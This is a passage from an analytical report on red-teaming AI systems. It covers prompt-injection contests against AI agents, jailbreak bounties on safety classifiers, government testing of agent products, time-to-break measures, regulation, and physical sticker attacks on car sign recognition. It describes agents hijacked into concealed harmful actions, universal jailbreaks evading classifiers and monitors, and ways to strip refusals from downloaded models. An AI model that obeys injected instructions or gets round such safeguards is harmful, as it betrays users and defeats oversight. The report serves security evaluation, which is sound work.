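If a model had only a limited number of flaws, contestants would gradually run out of new ones to find. Suppose 200 different attacks work against an assistant and contestants find them at random. Once they have found 150, only a quarter remain, so they should find new ones about a quarter as often as at the start, and a graph of the total found against the number of attempts would flatten.

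In the contest, participants found successful attacks at a roughly constant rate against all 13 models, "with no sign of a plateau" (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). They were evidently not close to running out of attacks that worked.

The straight line is weaker evidence about the number of separate weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact copies, so a successful attack with one word changed counted as another success. In the test set built from the contest, 63 attacks used the same template, which presented the conversation as a simulation. One person submitted all 63, and the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. New scenarios in the second week and contestants' growing skill could also have kept the line straight while older weaknesses were running out.

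A graph of distinct weaknesses against attempts would come closer to answering the question. Even a count of the scenarios in which contestants succeeded gives a different picture of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the final results, contestants beat it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, despite about 12,000 attempts, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

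An attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another. To measure how well this works, Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 successful attacks once on every model that could handle the scenario.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

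Attacks that worked on robust models carried over to weaker ones far more often than the reverse. Results from the 2025 challenge showed the same tendency, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the earlier results, Zou put the share of attacks that carried over at 15 to 50 percent. These findings help explain why Jain and colleagues' replayed attacks worked only 12 percent of the time on other models, since the rate depends heavily on the source and target models.

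Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on well-trained models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that some of the 44 attacks on Opus were improved versions of attacks on weaker models, since contestants could switch between models. Such attacks would still work on the weaker models, and the organisers acknowledge that this adaptation may have inflated the transfer rates. They could separate the two explanations by assigning each contestant to a single model.

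Under either explanation, a company will learn little about a strong model's security by testing it only with attacks developed against weak models. If the company uses a weaker model, it should assume that published attacks on stronger models will often work on its own. The organisers therefore restricted access to the data. They published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes.

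The experiment also gives a rough idea of how reliable a recorded success is. The contest had run each attack only once, and many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same models. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models reproduced about as well as those on weaker models, but even their success rate was often not far above 50 percent.

### How much the rates say about real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as measures of real-world security. Effort was uneven, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. To limit this, the organisers gave the models random names that differed for each participant and made the default choice of model effectively random. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. Popularity is therefore less likely to explain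 the ranking, but the attackers may still have differed in skill.

The attackers also knew more than a real outsider would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, they knew the exact action they had to cause, and they could see which tools the agent had used. The organisers asked companies to switch off separate filters that would normally block some attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to this kind of attack.

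Other features of the contest push the rates down, so that description is too strong. The average includes failed attempts by beginners, and the concealment rule excludes attacks that did harm openly. Contestants could also see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average.

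CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a more modest reason to run contests: they show what attacks dedicated people can find against models that already resist known ones. CAISI plans to use the contest data to improve its own tests.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times with new models and scenarios. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The first-quarter round had 28 scenarios involving irreversible harm, such as destroying data or moving money. The organisers selected 1,130 attacks from this round for a test set. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on this set is not directly comparable with newer models' scores, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was included in the round.

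Contestants in a separate one-week bounty attacked Claude Sonnet 5 directly in 11 new scenarios. The organisers allowed each person only one successful attack per scenario and model, which removed the incentive to submit many versions of one success. Anthropic reports these success rates per attempt:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
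| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |
| Least robust model in the contest | 14.29% |

The sevenfold difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 is good evidence of progress, because contestants attacked both models in the same scenarios during the same week. Comparing Sonnet 5's result with the 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 in the earlier contest would be much less reliable, because the scenarios and rules had changed.

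Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, while other companies' models ran as their customers would use them, possibly with protections. This probably puts Claude at a disadvantage in the comparison. In its own browser test, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without such protections and in none with the strongest set switched on.

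Contests can also lag behind releases. Anthropic was still setting up the live bounty for Opus 5 when it published the model's system card in July 2026.

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest worth $300,000, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2. According to Reflection AI, the targets included the software that runs agents in real products, so the contest came closer to testing a whole system than earlier rounds did.

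Finding enough capable attackers has become harder. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models.

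A falling success rate could mean that models have improved or that contestants have become weaker. Organisers could help tell which by including the same older model in every round as a positive control. If contestants still beat it as often as before, a lower success rate against new models would be stronger evidence that the models have improved.

### Bug bounties

The owner of a bug bounty may hear only about successes, and cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many people tried and failed. Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers are unusually informative because the company also published how many people took part and roughly how long they spent.

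Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen what users send to Claude and what it answers, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early test by invited participants. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. It asked for a single method because someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on the test, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, that version of the classifiers also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

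Anthropic built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. For a week in February 2025, it invited the public to try to make this version answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

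If the first version had a flaw that each participant independently had about a 1 in 339 chance of finding, there would still be about a 58 percent chance that all 183 people in the first test would miss it. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what the most skilled attacker in a larger group could do. Because the two versions differed, this doesn't show that the first one had such a flaw.

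The size of the prize matters too. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2026 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. An expert who thinks they have a 1 percent chance of winning can expect to earn $250, or about four hours' pay at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues estimated for a professional penetration tester. People also enter for interest or reputation, but a prize of this size gives most experts little financial reason to spend weeks on a hard problem. Someone who finds a jailbreak might also keep it to themselves or sell it for more than the prize.

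The rules also limit what can be concluded if nobody claims the prize. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) gives the terms of OpenAI's bounty, whose testing period ran from April 28 to July 27. Applicants needed experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. A single prompt had to get answers to five biological safety questions, each in a new conversation, without triggering the moderation system. Only attacks on GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop application counted, so attacks through the ChatGPT website or the API were out of scope.

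A real attacker could use a different jailbreak for each question. In Anthropic's public test, three of the four people who got every question answered did so without a method that Anthropic counted as fully universal. OpenAI offered smaller awards for partial successes, which would reveal some findings like these, but knowing only whether anyone won the main prize would not.

An unclaimed prize means only that nobody reported a qualifying attack under the prize's terms. It is stronger evidence of security if the owner also states how many people tried, how experienced they were and how long they worked. It would also help if the owner included a positive control, such as secretly adding a version with a known flaw and offering the same prize for breaking it.

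## Expert red-team exercises and what is published about them

An expert team invited by a product's owner can read design documents, question the engineers and attack any part of the product, whereas bug bounty participants work from outside and look for whatever the rules reward. These expert teams are small, and most public knowledge of their work comes from the companies that invited them.

### How Microsoft works through a product

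*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fuller accounts of expert red-teaming. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products.

A red team starts by considering what damage is possible, based on what the system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The same model carries much less risk when it helps people write stories than when it summarises patients' records. Knowing a model's limits also saves effort. Large models can often read encoded text that small ones can't, so attacks hidden in such encodings are hardly worth trying on a small model.

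For each attack, the team records which system it attacked, whom it imitated, what steps it took, what weakness it exploited and what effect the attack had. It may imitate a scammer, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team then gives its findings to the product's developers, who design the fixes.

One of the paper's five case studies covers most of this sequence in a service that used AI to process videos. Testers examined the software around the model and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, with a well-known type of flaw. An attacker who uploaded a specially made file could get the server to reach internal resources that outsiders should never see. The developers updated FFmpeg to remove the flaw. They also moved it into an isolated environment with no network access, which should limit the damage from future flaws.

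The other four cases are less about break-ins. Testers found that one model was much easier to jailbreak through pictures than through text, and that another could make scam phone calls when connected to speech software. They also examined how a chatbot responds to users in distress and whether an image generator reproduces gender stereotypes. So probably not all of the 100 products had the kind of security test that an email assistant needs.

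Microsoft's testers moved from fully manual testing to PyRIT, their own open-source tool, which generates and scores attacks in bulk, but they still need people for much of the judging. Language models could recognise hate speech reliably enough, but not dangerous advice on medicine, hacking or weapons, so the team brought in specialists. Microsoft's paper doesn't include how many flaws the team found or how many the developers fixed, so readers can't tell how much more secure the products became.

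In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, a programme to draw on more outside expertise. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages and regions who can join Microsoft's tests. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for one of its groups. If all 18 got that much, the total was $450,000. The gifts don't require any tests or results, which protects the researchers' independence but also means that the money doesn't buy a test of any particular product.

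### Government testers

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 examination of ChatGPT Agent, the company's product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. A team from the US government's CAISI had early access to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the released version. The team found two new security vulnerabilities but at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then found that it could bypass those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking.

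The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems a user's agent could access during a session, and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI attacked the fixed version.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistaken first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI. Whoever made it, the mistake supports Sinha and colleagues' argument for merging AI and cyber red teams, because conventional security testers might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and testers who knew only language models might never have found them.

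Britain's AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, on safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers. Several flaws were simple configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass moderation.

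Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its constitutional classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of the flaws they found individually. But one universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers so effectively that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Replaying the original attack can't show whether such a redesign has stopped the rest of the class, so testers need new attacks.

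Both companies gave the testers far more access than a real attacker would have. The testers could see classifier scores or a safety monitor's written reasoning, and they had versions of the models without guardrails. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages make testing faster, but they also mean that a success overstates what an outsider could do. If the testers fail despite them, that is stronger evidence of security than an outsider's failure would be.

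These arrangements are voluntary. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing in September 2026, when only selected US organisations could use the model. AISI could still find flaws later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch. Other companies have extended their cooperation. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements with the US and British governments, including work with the US on shared data sets and more reproducible adversarial testing methods.

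### How long it takes to break a system

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. A pass-or-fail result would no longer distinguish between them, so AISI also measures how long its experts need to break each one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a newly invented attack.

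AISI attributes progress of this kind to extra layers of defence and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The progress is uneven across subjects and developers. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the same model is often much easier to jailbreak on others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at around 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and five hours for others'. Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any separate monitor.

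Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. If they are right, it makes sense to measure the effort an attack takes. At Lin and colleagues' rate of $60 an hour for a professional, the cost of an attack in AISI's comparison rose from $10 to about $420. That might deter someone who is merely curious, who would also need much longer than an expert, but not a well-funded group.

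Breaking a system also takes less time once somebody has published a working attack. AISI's expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes because another person had already found and published the method. An owner would need to know both how long it takes to find a new attack and how quickly the company blocks an attack once it becomes public.

Testers who give up cause a statistical problem. Suppose five experts each get up to 40 hours to break the email assistant. One succeeds after 6 hours and another after 15, while the other three fail. The two successes took an average of 10.5 hours, but this ignores 120 hours of failed work. If successes come at a constant rate, a better estimate is the total time worked divided by the number of successes:

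(6 + 15 + 3 × 40) / 2 = 70.5 hours.

With only two successes, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 580 hours. AISI's seven-hour figure comes from a single attack on a single system, which is too little evidence for fine comparisons. A fortyfold difference is harder to explain by luck, though part of it could come from which expert did the work.

The number of hours it takes to develop a jailbreak also doesn't measure the risk of getting caught. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak set off a large number of moderation flags. Outside a test, OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the jailbreak was finished. For an attacker who can't easily get new accounts, the number of flags may matter more than the number of hours.

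OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected to find similar ones. These times don't show that safeguards got worse since 2025, because the subject was different and the testers could see the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning.

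OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent at first and none after further repairs. Because that last result applies only to one jailbreak, AISI's expectation of more jailbreaks is a better guide to what a new attacker would find.

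In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but a refusal rate on a fixed test doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a working attack. Expert time may also become a poor measure of security, because attackers can now use computing power for part of the work. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

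### The exercise with 139 findings

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, the targets included Meta's Llama model, a tool for making video avatars and a commercial AI security product. Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English. Participants also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

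NIST never published the completed report. Several people told WIRED that the agency held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected the objection was to the framework's material on diversity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government's interest had shifted to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests the change of government was not the only cause. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The evidence is mostly anonymous testimony, and more than one of these explanations could be true.

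Political opposition to red teaming itself is a less likely explanation, because the administration's July 2025 AI action plan called for the same kind of exercise. The plan also ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

Company representatives attended, so the developers may have learned about the flaws and repaired them. Other companies with similar products could not learn from the results. The public also can't tell whether 139 findings is a lot, since the reported figures don't include the number of attempts, the severity of the findings or how many shared a cause.

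### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues reviewed recent red-teaming exercises and the research literature, and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They allowed that companies may be using red teaming effectively in private, but complained that public descriptions are too vague for anyone else to tell. They proposed a bank of questions for testers to answer.

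Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming without proper follow-up is "merely a performative exercise". By this standard, CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent did well on repair, since OpenAI acted within a day. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair in only one of their five cases. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend that red teams join at the design stage. A team could then ask whether an email assistant needs to forward mail to new addresses at all, and the developer might not have to defend that function later.

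Interviews with companies suggest that many once did little testing. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In 2023 Jaron Mink and colleagues published interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies didn't defend their models. The obstacles included a lack of motivation and training, difficulty in judging the risk, and company goals that favoured other work. Both samples are small and mostly reflect practice before AI agents became common, so they are better evidence about the obstacles than about how many companies test their systems today.

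The leading developers now publish much more than companies did then, but with large gaps.

| Exercise | What the public account gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021–2024 | Over 80 operations, five case studies | Numbers of flaws found and repaired |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two flaws, about 50% success, repair within one business day | Number of runs, hours worked, result of any retest |
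| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Hours worked, severity of each flaw |
| NIST exercise, 2024 | 139 ways around safeguards | Number of attempts, severity, repairs |
| AISI on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal hacking jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Number of rounds, exact times |

Some accounts give both the total number of attacks and the number that succeeded. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Kaur points out that the success rate depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so even these figures need context.

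Practitioners can fairly reply to their critics that publishing details would help attackers, which is why AISI withholds the contents of its high-risk tests. This justifies keeping techniques secret, but not the hours spent, the number of attempts or the share of flaws repaired. OpenAI's account of the CAISI test gives the effect of the flaws, the success rate and the repair time without enabling anyone to repeat the attack.

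The other reply is that red teams don't produce what critics are asking them for. Bullwinkel and colleagues see a red team's job as looking for new kinds of harm in a particular product. Finding one is useful even if nobody counts the failed attempts. This is a fair defence of the work, but a company that uses it can't also cite the exercise as evidence that its product is secure.

### What the law requires

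Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate those models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must also describe their internal and external red teaming in technical documentation, which regulators can demand but the public doesn't see.

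In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with some exceptions, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code will therefore improve reporting to regulators more than to customers.

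Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It requires protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data, but the duties for these systems don't apply yet. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, so a company that builds one on somebody else's model may have no specific duty under the Act to red-team it, even though the company itself built the forwarding tool and set up the access to the mailbox.

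In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither this law nor the EU's sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours of red-teaming, so developers and regulators can still disagree about how much effort is required.

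### Assurance cases

Test results are only part of the evidence a regulator or customer uses to decide whether a system is secure enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long organised such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting.

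For the email assistant, the main claim might be that an outsider who can only send email cannot get a confidential message out of the mailbox. Four smaller claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The forwarding tool sends only to addresses the user approved | Machine-checked proof | Customers run different code from the code in the proof |
| The model rarely issues a forbidden command | Adaptive attacks by a team that also found a planted flaw | Attackers have more time or better tools |
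| Nobody can get around the model through the mail server | Penetration test | Someone finds a new flaw in an old component |
| The owner notices repeated attacks and stops them | Drill with simulated attacks | An attacker spreads the attempts over many users |

Writing the case this way shows which evidence is missing. It can also show that a weakness in one part matters less than it seems. Suppose there is no proof for the forwarding tool, and a red team gets the model to issue a forbidden command with 2 percent of its emails. Mail leaves the building only if the tool also lets the command through, so the chance of a breach per email is

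P(model fails) × P(tool fails, given that the model failed).

The second factor is conditional on the model being fooled, because an email that fools the model may also produce a command that the tool handles badly. Testers can measure this factor by giving the tool the commands that successful attacks produced. If the tool blocks all 200 commands in such a test, and they are reasonably independent, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1.5 percent. Assuming that attacks fool the model exactly 2 percent of the time, the chance of a breach is then below about 0.03 percent per email for attacks like those in the test.

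AISI's example safety case for safeguards against misuse, which Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, gives time-to-break a similar role. A hypothetical developer has a red team estimate the effort needed to get past its safeguards, then enters the estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do. The developer updates the calculation after release, so a newly published jailbreak would immediately raise the estimated risk and might oblige the developer to act. The weakest part is the estimate of how attackers respond to the effort required, for which there is little data.

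An assurance case can also be done just for show. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined its safety case for the official review in 2009. He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. They had missed serious fire hazards that a careful analysis should have caught. A developer can reduce this risk by asking a red team to look for untested claims in the argument itself.

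## Tests on vehicles, sensors and military systems

Most published attacks on AI in vehicles target a model running on a computer, so they provide little evidence of how a whole machine would behave. A car or drone senses its surroundings while it moves and may combine many sensor readings before it acts. This can defeat an attack that works on a single photograph, but it can also make some attacks easier.

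### Between the laboratory and the road

An attacker who alters a real road sign can change only its surface, rather than every pixel as in a digital image. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties of attacking a physical sign. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the lens or the sign. Printers can't reproduce every colour accurately. The alterations to the sign also have to be large enough for a camera to pick up, which makes them easier for people to notice.

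A complete machine adds more obstacles for an attacker. It may have several sensors, so a sticker that fools the camera may not affect a laser scanner. It may track objects over time, so one misread frame makes no difference. A human operator may also notice the mistake and take over, although someone who has learned to trust the machine may not be watching.

### Altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers to look like graffiti because people tend to ignore graffiti on road signs. They tested the stickers first with photographs from set distances and angles, then with video from a car driving towards the sign. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused an image classifier to label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, the wrong answer the researchers had chosen, in all of the stationary photographs and 84.8 percent of the video frames. On a second classifier, stickers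 worked in 80 percent of the stationary tests and 87.5 percent of the frames.

No car acted on the classifiers' outputs, although newspapers and technology sites presented the work as a danger to self-driving cars. The researchers had built both classifiers and had full access to them. The classifiers received images already cropped to the sign, so they did not have to locate it in a street scene.

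A detector is a program that finds objects in a scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) gave its main finding in its title, but by the end of that year researchers had made signs that did fool detectors, and Eykholt's group soon extended its own method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. The result showed that a real product could be attacked, but not how many other products had the same weakness.

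### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercially available cars. They presented the study at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them exactly, but the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

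Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from the cars with printed patches. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could learn a vehicle's model by reverse engineering, but Wang and colleagues knew of no reliable way to do this with commercial systems, so they designed each patch to fool a public model and hoped it would also fool the car. They tested 30 combinations (three attack methods, two public models and five pairings of a car with a type of sign) and ran each one three times.

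| Attack method | Success on the model it was designed for, as reproduced | Success on other models, in the original paper | Combinations that succeeded on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt's group, 2018) | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7 percent) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6 percent on unfamiliar models in the original papers. The laboratory results also did not predict which method would do best. FTE never worked in these tests, although it had by far the highest success rate on other models and its inventors had reported success against one unnamed commercial car.

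Errors in rebuilding the attacks probably don't explain why they failed. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild each attack because none of the original teams had published their code, but the rebuilt versions worked on the models they were designed for (second column of the table). The cars also recognised every unaltered sign, so a missed sign was due to the patch.

Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The average of 6.7 percent therefore understates how vulnerable that car was to these two attacks. The researchers reported the flaws to its manufacturer.

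Three runs per combination is very few, because an attack that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. However, no combination had mixed results, as some would have if many of the attacks had worked about half the time. More runs were hard to do because the researchers had to drive each car back to the start and change the patches by hand. Testing one car took over two hours. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the changing sunlight would have made the runs hard to compare.

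Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes all five brands on the list, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system.

### Cars that remember signs

The researchers noticed that the cars' displays didn't simply follow what the camera saw. To investigate, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software usually stops tracking a hidden object within about three seconds.

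This memory is useful to drivers. A new speed limit applies only beyond the sign, so the cars that read speed limits display the new one only as they pass it. Memory also makes a sign harder to hide, because the car needs to recognise it only once during the approach. Suppose the approach consists of m intervals, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each interval with probability x, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign all the way is

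x^m,

while the chance of making the car see a fake sign at least once is

1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and five intervals, the hiding attack succeeds 3 percent of the time and the fake-sign attack 97 percent. An average over video frames, the measure used in most earlier papers, would give 50 percent for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the older attacks on this basis, using rates they had measured at different distances. Even with full access to the model, RP2's success at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, and FTE's fell from 47.5 to 5.2 percent. SIB's hiding attack fell from 87.1 to 45.1 percent, but its fake stop sign reached 87.6 percent. These estimates are probably too low for hiding attacks and too high for fake signs, because the intervals aren't independent. A patch that fools a camera at one moment is likely to fool it a moment later.

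Memory can't explain every failed attack on the road, and Wang and colleagues call it only "one potential major factor". The car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled has memory. The commercial models may differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to work, but outsiders can't easily tell because the manufacturers don't publish their designs.

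The low speed of the test may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit on the roof of the parking structure they used. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4. If an attack had a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each second, then by the formula it would have about a 10 percent chance of keeping the sign hidden for 22 seconds and a 66 percent chance of keeping it hidden for 4.

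On these cars, laboratory success rates greatly overstated the danger of hidden signs. Part of the protection was probably accidental, since the memory seems to have been built for the driver's display. A manufacturer unaware of its security benefit might remove it in an update. The memory also makes fake signs more dangerous, but Wang and colleagues didn't test those on the cars.

### GARD

The US military had already paid for a large programme on attacks of this kind. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 and ended it in 2024. The programme funded research into why models can be fooled and into defences that would work against many kinds of attack, including ones nobody had thought of yet. It also aimed to give researchers a common way to test such defences.

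Two Six Technologies built the shared platform, Armory, which runs attacks and defences under the same conditions so that teams can compare results. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, contributed more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Google researchers wrote exercises to help people avoid common mistakes in testing defences. DARPA made these resources public in December 2021.

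GARD produced better testing tools but no general defence. Its photographs include real light, distance and printing errors, but still images can't show how a moving vehicle with several sensors and a memory would behave. DARPA later concluded that researchers had mostly tested attacks in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

### SABER

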